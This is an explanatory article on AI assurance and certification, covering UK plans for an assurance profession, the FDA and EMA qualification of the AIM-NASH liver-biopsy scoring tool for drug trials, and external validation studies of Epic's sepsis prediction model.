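# AI assurance: what it certifies and how the context of use enters into trust

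## What AI assurance is and what can be certified

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. It includes bias audits of hiring software, clinical evidence for medical tools, safety tests of driverless cars and inspections of a company's risk management. The result may be a private report to a manager or a certificate, which is a written statement by an independent body that something meets specified requirements. The main difficulty is identifying what has been certified. An AI company, its model and one hospital's use of the model could each have a certificate, and a buyer can easily mistake one for another.

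The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) distinguishes between measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring means gathering data on how a system functions, including how it performs in different contexts. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a standard or in a regulator's guidance. Communicating means giving the findings to the people who have to act on them. A laboratory that tests a system but doesn't share the results has not provided assurance.

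*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit, describes the aim of assurance as "justified trust". It distinguishes trust, which is people's reliance on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that reliance. People can trust an untrustworthy system and run risks they haven't noticed, or avoid a trustworthy one and lose its benefits. Justified trust is hard to achieve because someone has to find out whether the system is trustworthy, then explain the evidence to people who usually lack the knowledge to check it themselves.

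The word "assurance" comes from accounting. Investors cannot go through a company's books themselves, so an auditor examines them and reports. CDEI adopted the accountants' list of what an assurance engagement needs: three parties (the company responsible, the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the result), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, enough relevant and reliable evidence, and a conclusion. AI fits this scheme less well than company accounts do, mainly because of the subject matter and the criteria. It is often unclear where an AI system ends, and people disagree about how to measure a property such as fairness. The government's 2024 guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". CDEI had already observed in 2021 that AI auditors were working without commonly accepted standards, so their services resembled consultancy and relied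 heavily on the auditor's own judgement.

### Who checks, and who checks the checker

When a bakery tests its own gluten-free bread with a kit, it is carrying out a first-party assessment. If a supermarket that wants to stock the bread sends an inspector, this is usually called a second-party assessment in product standards, because the supermarket has an interest as a buyer. A third-party assessment is carried out by an outside body with no interest in buying the bread.

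In the bakery example, measuring the gluten in a loaf and judging the result is an evaluation. An audit is more structured, with an inspector checking the flour store, cleaning log and test records against written criteria. Certification is written confirmation from an independent body that the bread meets the requirements for the label. In accreditation, a national body examines the certifier and recognises it as competent and impartial. Britain's is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). CDEI says that accreditation bodies "check the checkers". Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for showing that a thing meets its requirements, whether by testing, inspection or certification.

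Definitions of a third-party assessor differ. The UK guidance describes an independent assessor as one with no "user interest" in the thing under assessment. By that definition, a certifier paid by the baker is still a third party. In *Going pro?*, a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use a stricter definition. They count an assessor who has a contract with the client as a second party, and only one without such a contract, such as a reviewer appointed by a government, as a third party. They concede that the distinction blurs in practice and that people call both kinds of assessment an "independent audit".

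The disagreement matters because a company that pays for its own certification can usually also choose the certifier and decide which systems to submit. CDEI warned that companies can commission assurance selectively, on the points that matter most to their reputation, and called the result "ethics washing". To judge a "third-party audit", a reader needs to know who paid for it and who set its scope.

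### What a certificate can be about

A certifier can examine a product, the organisation that makes it or the person who does the work. With AI, there are more things to examine. The UK government's guidance distinguishes between the model (its example is GPT-4), the system that people use (ChatGPT, built on that model) and the broader operational context, which covers the organisation around the system, the decisions it feeds into and the people those decisions affect.

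Suppose a vendor sells software that sifts job applications, built on another company's language model. At least seven different certificates are conceivable.

| Object | What a certificate could confirm | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model reached a stated score on stated tests | Everything the vendor built around the model, and every task the tests left out |
| Application | The sifting software works to its specification | Whether the specification suits the employer who buys it |
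| Use | The software is fit to shortlist warehouse staff at one employer, where a recruiter reviews each rejection | Other employers, other jobs, and the same job once the recruiter stops reviewing |
| Statistic | An auditor correctly calculated the pass rates of men and women last year | Whether those rates are acceptable, and whether the software picks good workers |
| Process | The vendor tests for bias by a recognised method | The results of the tests |
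| Organisation | The vendor runs a working system for managing AI risks | The quality of any particular product |
| Professional | The auditor has relevant knowledge and follows a code of conduct | Every system the auditor examines, and whether clients disclosed enough |

All seven could be true and the software could still do harm. They could all be useful, and a careful employer might want several. But the employer cannot use one in place of another, because a well-run company can sell a bad product and a good model can be part of a badly designed application.

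Some of these objects are much easier to certify than others, and this influences which certificates are created. CDEI advised standards bodies to begin with a standard for management systems. It pointed to early sustainability labels, which covered farming practices because inspectors can observe those more easily than their environmental effects. It doubted that people would ever agree on general performance thresholds, since acceptable risk varies by use. This reasoning is sensible, but the objects that are easiest to assess, a company's procedures and an auditor's qualifications, are also the least direct evidence of whether the software wrongly rejects an applicant.

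### Trustworthy for what, and to whom

A certified gluten-free loaf is safe for a customer with coeliac disease but may be dangerous to one with a nut allergy. If a café puts it through the same toaster as ordinary bread, it is no longer safe for the customer with coeliac disease either, even though the baker did everything right. Whether the bread deserves trust depends on who eats it and how it is handled after it leaves the bakery.

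The main official definitions of trustworthy AI allow for differences in context. The AI vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Those expectations differ. An employer expects software that sifts job applications to find good staff quickly, while an applicant expects not to be rejected because of a postcode. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, safety, privacy and the management of harmful bias. Under the framework, the balance between them depends on the context of use.

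*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) draws on the philosophy of trust, in which trusting someone means believing that they will stick to a particular commitment, or "contract". The paper argues that all human trust in AI has this form, so trusting an AI means believing that it will uphold some set of contracts in some context. It also argues that any discussion of this trust must make the contracts explicit. For example, a model may keep a contract to give correct answers while breaking another to perform equally well for men and women.

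*Trust in AI* (2022) describes the task as producing a score for the subjective likelihood that a model *f* will succeed on a contract *C*, given the available evidence *E* about how the model behaves. In symbols, that is roughly P(*f* succeeds on *C* | *E*). The formula cannot express the trustworthiness of *f* alone, because without *C* there is nothing to estimate. The score also doesn't settle what to do. Someone still has to combine scores for many contracts with an analysis of the possible consequences, and then decide how much human involvement to keep. For example, a score of 95 per cent might be ample for sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable for dosing a patient.

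*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a person can believe that an AI will keep its contract for reasons unrelated to the AI's performance, such as a polished interface. Trust is warranted only when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. This is close to the British idea of "justified trust", and it means that the assessor's job is to supply evidence connecting the person's belief to the system's behaviour.

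If the software engineer Mary Shaw is right, people can write down less of the contract than Jacovi and colleagues would need. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) argues that fitness for purpose depends on context, which determines both the properties that matter and the level of confidence each one needs. But much of that context is tacit. She recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The screens gave the operators less control over the plant than the company had expected, because experienced staff had been catching trouble early by noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around, a safeguard that no specification mentioned.

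When an employer installs software to sift job applications, the recruiter who used to notice odd gaps in the shortlist may no longer see the applications. An assessor can test the software thoroughly against its written requirements and still miss this, because the requirements do not cover it. According to CDEI, testing can show whether a system meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements suit the use. CDEI adds that most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing.

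So the contract in a certificate is usually narrower than the trust people place in the system. The practical remedy is to write down as many of the conditions as possible. Engineers of driverless cars specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car should work properly, and EU law relies on a product's "intended purpose".

### A profession in the making

The people who set those conditions and test against them need to be good at it, and clients currently have few ways to tell whether they are. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. It puts the market's value at £1.01 billion in 2024 and its workforce at about 12,500 people. It also projects that the market will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about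 30 per cent a year.

A notice from the trade association techUK, reposted by Publicnow, divides the 524 firms into 84 specialised assurance companies, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 businesses that adopt AI and check it in-house. Fewer than one in six specialises in assurance, and the largest group builds AI itself. The roadmap acknowledges that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

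Quality is harder to establish than size. The government found that certifications in AI assurance skills already existed, but that none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Officials considered three routes to improvement:

- certify or register individual professionals;
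- certify the processes that assurance firms use, such as a method of bias audit;
- accredit the firms themselves.

The government chose to begin by certifying individuals. It argued that certifying processes would be slow and expensive, might imply a consensus on good practice that does not exist, and would be awkward because assurance firms often tailor their methods to each client. Accreditation needs standards to accredit against, and there were too few. Certifying AI products was outside the scope of the work, though the government said its approach could complement a product certification regime if one emerged.

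Britain therefore plans to certify auditors before it certifies what they audit. There is precedent for waiting. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), based on CDEI's interviews with experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, found that certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature. But the plan does not meet the accountants' requirement of suitable criteria, because a registered auditor with no agreed standard to audit against is still giving advice, though perhaps better advice.

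The 15 practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They disagreed about who should certify these professionals, and some warned that certification might not make practice consistent enough to raise its quality. Groves and colleagues recommend modular qualifications, partly because the competencies an assessor needs depend on where the AI is used, and differ between finance and social media, for example.

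Under the roadmap, a consortium is to do the groundwork. The government launched it on 9 June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (Britain's measurement institute) and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, BCS lists what the consortium should deliver in its first year: a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, an account of the information assessors need from clients, and recommendations on data standards and growing the profession.

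By late 2026 most of this was still in preparation. *One year on* (2026), techUK's notice for a September meeting, described ongoing work on the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs, and noted that the sector still had no agreed competency framework or professional body to uphold standards. The government had promised an £11 million innovation fund with a first round in spring 2026, but according to the September notice it was only then opening for applications. The most tangible result was a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a techUK paper of 30 November, Buckley (2026) counts the centre among the building blocks now in place and calls delivery of the roadmap "well underway", though her summary mentions no finished code or framework.

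### Four questions to ask of any scheme

AI assurance has no settled standards or recognised profession, so the holder of a certificate has to check what it is based on. Four questions cover most of what the holder needs to find out.

A certificate should define what it covers specifically enough to exclude other things. For example, it should name a particular version of an application rather than "our AI". If the certificate covers a company, the buyer still knows little about the product.

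An assessor can account for the context of use by testing the system on the people and tasks it will be used for. A certifier can limit the certificate to one stated use. Often the scheme leaves context to the customer, who may not realise that they are now responsible for checking it.

The evidence an assessor needs may range from a folder of policies to what the roadmap calls "white box" access to the system's inner workings. If a scheme requires only documents, the assessor can establish only what those documents contain. Assessors complain that clients hold information back, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes because they do not know what is relevant. One possible technical fix is a secure enclave, in which an evaluator can test a system without exposing confidential material. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted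 this approach.

**What happens when the system or its use changes?** Shaw describes a failure in ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion. In her paraphrase of the company's first analysis, it had validated its last code release in February, the code had run well for months, and that night it had sent out only data. Developers of AI systems have many more ways to change behaviour without changing what the assessor examined, and customers can change how they use a system without telling anyone. A certification scheme may respond with an expiry date, a fresh test after each major update, or continuous monitoring, which Buckley wants for essential services. If it has no provision for change, the certificate describes the system only as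 it was on the day of the assessment.

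## A liver-biopsy reader approved for one use

On 8 December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had approved an AI tool, AIM-NASH, for only one use, which is scoring images of liver biopsies in clinical trials of drugs for a serious liver disease. Its maker, the Boston company PathAI, now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist. The FDA calls this kind of approval "qualification", and it allows any drug company to use the tool in its approved role without proving again that it works. AIM-NASH was the first AI tool for drug development to receive it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had qualified the tool earlier in 2025, and its description of the permitted use specifies even the model of slide scanner.

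### Why pathologists disagree

The disease is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a severe form of fatty liver disease. Fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death. MASH affects millions of Americans, according to the FDA (2025). Specialists renamed the disease in 2023, but the tool's name still uses the old term, non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH).

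Finding out whether a drug prevents cirrhosis or death takes years, so the FDA can grant a MASH drug accelerated approval based on improvements in liver tissue and wait for longer-term results before giving full approval. Pathologists' scores of liver biopsies help determine who can join a trial and whether the drug seems to work.

A pathologist scores four features on two stained slides. Fat and inflammation each get 0 to 3 points, and "ballooning", the swelling of damaged liver cells, gets 0 to 2. The sum of these three is the activity score. The fourth feature is fibrosis, or scarring, which has stages from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis). Trials commonly admit patients with an activity score of at least 4. One common measure of success, "MASH resolution", requires a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1, so a single ballooning point can decide whether a patient counts as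 a success.

Even experts often disagree about these points, both with each other and with their own earlier readings. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), the main validation study of AIM-NASH, found that two specialists reading the same biopsy gave it the same inflammation score only 45 per cent of the time. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which pathologists who read a slide twice gave it the same score between 37 and 74 per cent of the time, depending on the feature.

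Some of this comes from the tissue, since the disease can be unevenly spread within a sample. Pathologists also differ over what counts as a feature and how much of it is needed to score a point. In one part of the validation study, three pathologists looked for ballooned cells in small regions of the slides. One found them in 111 regions, another in 92 and the third in 71. All three found them in only 65 of the 118 regions where at least one did.

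Such noise can hide the effect of a drug that works. Companies compensate by enrolling more patients or by paying several pathologists to read every biopsy, which makes trials slower and more expensive. A tool that scored biopsies consistently would help even if it were no more accurate than a good pathologist.

### The permitted use

Drug regulators call the specific role and scope of such a tool its "context of use". The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets these conditions for AIM-NASH:

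- Companies may use it in phase 2 and phase 3 trials for MASH, the middle and late stages of testing in patients.
- It may inform decisions about which patients to enrol, and about whether the drug met any goals that depend on biopsies.
- It supplies the three activity scores and the fibrosis stage.
- It assists a single central pathologist, who checks that the sample is usable, looks for other findings, and accepts or rejects each of the four scores.
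- The laboratory should scan the slides with an Aperio AT2 scanner.

The FDA's version appears similar. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes it as covering enrolment and biopsy-based endpoints for accelerated approval, in the same two phases, with the tool aiding a pathologist's review. PathAI's original proposal sounded broader than the aid for pathologists that the FDA qualified more than five years later. Its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, which reached the FDA in April 2020 by the company's own timeline, presented the model's scores as a "surrogate endpoint", a measure that stands in for patients' health.

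The pathologist has limited power to reject a score. Under the workflow that the EMA reviewed, a pathologist who differs from AIM-NASH by one point accepts its score. Only a difference of two points sends the slide to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score stands. But the ballooning scale runs only from 0 to 2, so no pathologist can differ by two points when AIM-NASH gives a 1. A pathologist who sees no ballooning would have to accept the 1, and the patient would not count as a case of MASH resolution.

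Pulaski and colleagues defend the two-point rule as a way to limit individual bias. They have a point, because pathologists who could adjust every score would bring back the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove. Pathologists can still reject a slide because the sample is poor or shows another disease. But the FDA describes them as "fully responsible for final interpretation", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes them accept scores they think are wrong.

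In practice, the pathologists changed very little. Pulaski and colleagues found that AIM-NASH agreed with the expert consensus almost equally well with or without a pathologist on all four features. The EMA reports that the number of rejections had so far been negligible. The pathologist therefore seems to contribute mainly by checking the sample and catching other diseases, rather than by correcting the scores.

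The EMA also worried about the rejected slides, because a single trial might mix two scoring methods, with AIM-NASH determining most of the scores and pairs of pathologists determining the rest. The agency advises drug companies to check whether the drug's apparent effect depends on which method they use for the rejected slides.

### What the tests found

To build AIM-NASH, PathAI first trained image-recognition networks to mark fat, ballooned cells, inflammation and scar tissue, using 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. It then trained a second set of networks to turn the resulting maps into scores, using ten pathologists' scores as examples. These networks also estimated how far each of the ten tended to score high or low, so that the finished tool could leave those biases out. PathAI then locked the model (stopped training it) and began the validation.

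The training images were unbalanced. Only 3.6 per cent of the fibrosis images showed stage 0, while 35 per cent showed stage 4. The EMA asked whether the model had seen enough mild disease. PathAI had given rare cases extra weight in training, and it promised to monitor the model's performance on them.

Iyer and colleagues ran the model ten times on each slide image and got identical scores every time, which PathAI (2025) advertises as "100% repeatable". This test is easy to pass, because a fixed program should give the same answer to the same file. Rescanning the glass slide is a harder test, since each scan produces a slightly different image. When Pulaski and colleagues rescanned 150 biopsies, the scores matched 93 to 96 per cent of the time with one scanner on three different days, and 85 to 91 per cent of the time with three scanners in three laboratories.

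The researchers wanted to show with statistical confidence that agreement was above 85 per cent. Agreement between laboratories met that target only for ballooning and narrowly missed it for the other three features. AIM-NASH was still far more consistent than the pathologists.

Accuracy is harder to establish, because nobody has an independent record of the correct score. The researchers treated the consensus of expert pathologists as the correct score. Two pathologists read each biopsy, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the earlier study by Iyer and colleagues, the model's kappa against a consensus ranged from 0.62 for fibrosis to 0.74 for fat.

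The validation study was much larger, with about 13,000 readings of more than 1,400 biopsies from four completed trials. It compared pathologists working alone with pathologists using AIM-NASH.

| Feature | Two pathologists give the same score | AIM-NASH gives the same score in different laboratories | Kappa with consensus, pathologist alone | Kappa with consensus, pathologist using AIM-NASH | Result |
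|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 70% | 86% | 0.68 | 0.68 | No worse |
| Inflammation | 45% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.42 | Better |
| Ballooning | 56% | 91% | 0.41 | 0.56 | Better |
| Fibrosis | 62% | 87% | 0.65 | 0.65 | No worse |

"No worse" here means that the researchers could rule out a drop in kappa of more than 0.1. The gains came in the two features on which pathologists disagree most. They also raised kappa for the combined measures that trials use, from 0.51 to 0.63 for the activity score needed for enrolment and from 0.37 to 0.54 for MASH resolution. There was no gain for fibrosis, which Pulaski and colleagues call an influential predictor of long-term outcomes.

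A tougher test compared one pathologist using AIM-NASH with a panel working without it. The assisted pathologist again stayed within the permitted margin but was not superior on any feature. For fibrosis, the assisted pathologist's kappa with the reference panel was 0.65, compared with 0.72 for the unassisted panel.

The FDA and PathAI summarise these results differently. The FDA calls the assisted readings "similar" to those of individual pathologists when both are compared with expert consensus. PathAI claims superiority for ballooning, inflammation and the combined measures, and says the tool is as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The study supports the claim of superiority, but the claim about matching a consensus is generous, because the panel did better on fat and fibrosis.

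All these comparisons treat the experts' consensus as correct, so AIM-NASH could match it perfectly and still repeat its mistakes. In *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey*, eight of 13 liver pathologists agreed that biopsy reading is an imperfect gold standard for MASH, and four disagreed.

The developers also applied the tool to old drug trials. Iyer and colleagues re-scored biopsies from ATLAS, a trial of two drugs that had missed its main goal. Among patients who took both drugs, AIM-NASH's scores showed that fibrosis had improved without the disease worsening in 27 per cent, against 19 per cent by the trial pathologist's scores. The odds of improvement on the drugs were 2.2 times those on placebo by either method, though neither result was statistically significant. This suggests that AIM-NASH scored improvement more often in both groups, rather than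 being more sensitive to the drugs' effect. The EMA judged the published re-evaluations as a whole more favourably, concluding that the tool made trial results clearer without introducing bias.

PathAI supplied most of this evidence, with co-authors from drug companies and universities. The FDA and EMA helped design the validation, and the EMA reviewed details such as how the company had balanced its training images. Their involvement makes the evidence considerably stronger than a company's assessment of its own product. The range of pathologists was still limited, because PathAI generated all the validation data in the United States, although the biopsies came from global trials. The EMA recommended that PathAI include pathologists from other regions in any further validation.

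### The FDA's seven steps

In January 2025, while it was reviewing AIM-NASH, the FDA published a draft guidance with a more general method for judging AI in drug development, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It applies when sponsors, the companies that develop drugs and run the trials, use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs or for office tasks such as drafting documents. RAPS reported that the FDA's Tala Fakhouri has said the guidance covers endpoints derived from AI, so it would apply to a tool like AIM-NASH.

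The guidance defines credibility as trust in an AI model's performance for a particular context of use, which the sponsor has to establish by collecting evidence. The FDA drew on an engineering standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, ASME V&V 40. Engineers wrote that standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices. From it the FDA took three ideas for AI: the question of interest, the context of use and model risk. They make up the first three of its seven steps:

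1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model will predict, how people will use its output and what other evidence they will consider.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

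Model risk combines "model influence", which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and "decision consequence", which is how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA illustrates them with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to predict, from laboratory values and other baseline data, who can safely go home.

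In the proposed context of use, the model's output alone determines which participants are at low enough risk to leave, so its influence is high. The consequences of an error are also serious, because a participant could have the reaction at home, far from treatment. The model risk is therefore high, and the FDA would expect strict performance targets and detailed documentation.

A sponsor can also reduce the risk without improving the model. For example, a manufacturer uses AI to inspect the fill level of every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high here too. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch by other means, which makes the model's influence low and its risk medium.

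AIM-NASH is hard to place in this scheme. The consequence of an error is considerable, because it could help an ineffective drug win approval or prevent the approval of an effective one. The model's influence depends on how one describes the pathologist's role. It is moderate if the pathologist forms an independent judgement, but if a one-point disagreement has no effect, the model largely determines the score. The guidance advises sponsors to test the "human-AI team" where people review a model's output, and Pulaski and colleagues did so. That test can show how well the pair performs, but the sponsor still has to decide how much of the performance to attribute to the human.

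The plan in step 4 covers the model, its training data and its testing. The sponsor should test the model on data that played no part in development, such as data from a different trial. If the results are not good enough, step 7 allows the sponsor to add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add training data, introduce safeguards or change the modelling approach. If none of these works, the sponsor has to revise or abandon the context of use. The sponsor of Drug A might keep the model but have a doctor examine each participant before discharge.

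The method has no numerical thresholds. Sponsors and FDA staff rate the risk by judgement, and the FDA urges sponsors to discuss their plans with it early. This is sensible because the agency handles uses as different as cameras that check vials and models that predict deadly reactions. But it also means that sponsors and the FDA settle the criteria for success case by case, in meetings that outsiders cannot easily follow.

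The FDA guidance is not binding and does not seem to be final, since the US government's guidance portal still listed it as a draft in July 2026. That month Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. The agency has continued to publish on the subject, releasing ten guiding principles for AI in drug development jointly with the EMA in January 2026 (FDA, 2026).

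### What a drug company can rely on

Any company testing a MASH drug may now use AIM-NASH in its approved role and cite the qualification in applications to the FDA. According to PathAI, drug companies do not have to resubmit the evidence for the tool, and the FDA's drug centre will not review it again. They still have to show that their drugs work, because the qualification covers only the measuring tool.

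A hospital doctor diagnosing a patient gets no such benefit, because PathAI states that the tool is not for diagnostic use. Pulaski and colleagues explain that ordinary patients may differ from those in trials, so a diagnostic version could need further training or validation. The EMA adds that its opinion does not replace any requirements under European law on medical devices or AI.

The EMA's wording also does not cover some uses inside a trial. A company could not rely on the opinion if it used the tool without a pathologist, or if it used the finer, continuous scores that Iyer and colleagues developed to detect changes too small to move a patient up or down a whole point. The continuous scores may turn out to be more useful, but the agreed context of use covers only the standard ones.

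The approved use could become obsolete. The FDA has accepted a first proposal to qualify a non-invasive measure that could replace liver biopsies in MASH trials. Acceptance only starts the qualification process, which PathAI's experience suggests can take years. If the FDA qualifies the measure, trials may have far fewer biopsies for AIM-NASH to score.

The EMA's qualification applies only to the locked version of the tool. A "major" change, such as adding a substantial amount of new training data, would require more validation and might require a new qualification. Because the EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, PathAI and the drug company must document every change, even a minor one, in the application for any drug whose trials used the tool. The agency says it strongly encourages improvements to the model, but these rules give PathAI good reason not to make them.

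A locked model can also become less reliable as trials change. Pulaski and colleagues warn that new groups of patients, or drugs that act in new ways, could cause difficulties for the algorithm. PathAI therefore plans to check for changes in the trial population and for shifts in how often pathologists disagree with the tool by one or two points. The results will go to the EMA with drug applications that relied on AIM-NASH.

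The FDA's draft guidance treats change similarly, though it focuses on AI in drug manufacturing, where a model may run for years. Under the draft, sponsors should monitor performance, judge each change by its risk and, if necessary, retrain and retest the model. They should report changes that affect performance, and they can propose in advance which changes will not need the FDA's prior approval. The agency already accepts such change control plans for medical devices.

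## A hospital sepsis alarm, and approval for medical AI that changes

AIM-NASH works under conditions that drug companies control, with patients who met a trial's entry rules, one type of scanner and one central pathologist. Software on hospital wards, by contrast, has to work with patients, laboratories and habits that differ between hospitals and change over time. Researchers have documented the consequences most thoroughly for an alarm that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

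Doctors want a sepsis alarm because delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, released the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score at which the alarm goes off. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

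### The test at Michigan

In June 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that they used the records of 27,697 people, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, to compare the model's scores with what happened to the patients.

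Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63.

The researchers set the alarm to go off at a score of 6. It would have sounded in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33 per cent. Patient Safety Solutions noted that its specificity, the share of other patients for whom it stayed silent, was 83 per cent. About one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had gone without timely antibiotics, so it would have added little to what the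 doctors were already doing.

Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports the company's reply that hospitals need to set their own alarm thresholds, balancing missed cases against false alarms. They do, but changing the threshold would not improve the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A hospital that read only the developer's AUC would not have known that it measured how well the model predicted those codes.

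The problem extended beyond Michigan. In 2023 a team led by Patrick Lyons examined the model at nine hospitals in one network and again found that its performance varied. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined those results with two other studies, covering 922,754 cases in all, and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7 per cent, which means that almost none of the variation between the results was due to chance. The average is therefore of little use for predicting how well the model will perform at any one hospital.

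### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original weighted sum of risk factors with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. Epic's own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version in live use at four health systems, with 227,091 patient encounters. (Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 study.) All four had fine-tuned the model first. The new version performed better than the old one at every site and on every measure, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 broadly confirmed Epic's figures, but results still differed widely between sites.

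| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
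| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the alarm at each one to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. This required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Although both sites used the same product from the same supplier, Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's setting.

The last row of the table leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, because early scores are unreliable, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 per cent of all cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed, as a hospital manager reasonably might, would lower the alarm's sensitivity there from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

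According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

### When most alarms are false

At each of the four health systems, at most 26 per cent of alarms were correct. This share, the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model.

Take an alarm with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and a hospital with 1,000 patients. If 10 per cent of them have sepsis, the alarm goes off for 80 of those 100 patients. It also goes off for 90 of the 900 who do not have it. Of 170 alarms, 80 are right, which is 47 per cent. At a hospital where only 2 per cent have sepsis, it catches 16 of 20 cases and raises 98 false alarms, so only 14 per cent are right. The general formula is:

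PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The alarm is the same at both hospitals, but nurses at the first will find a sick patient nearly half the time they respond, compared with about one time in seven at the second. Nurses at the second hospital may well learn to ignore it.

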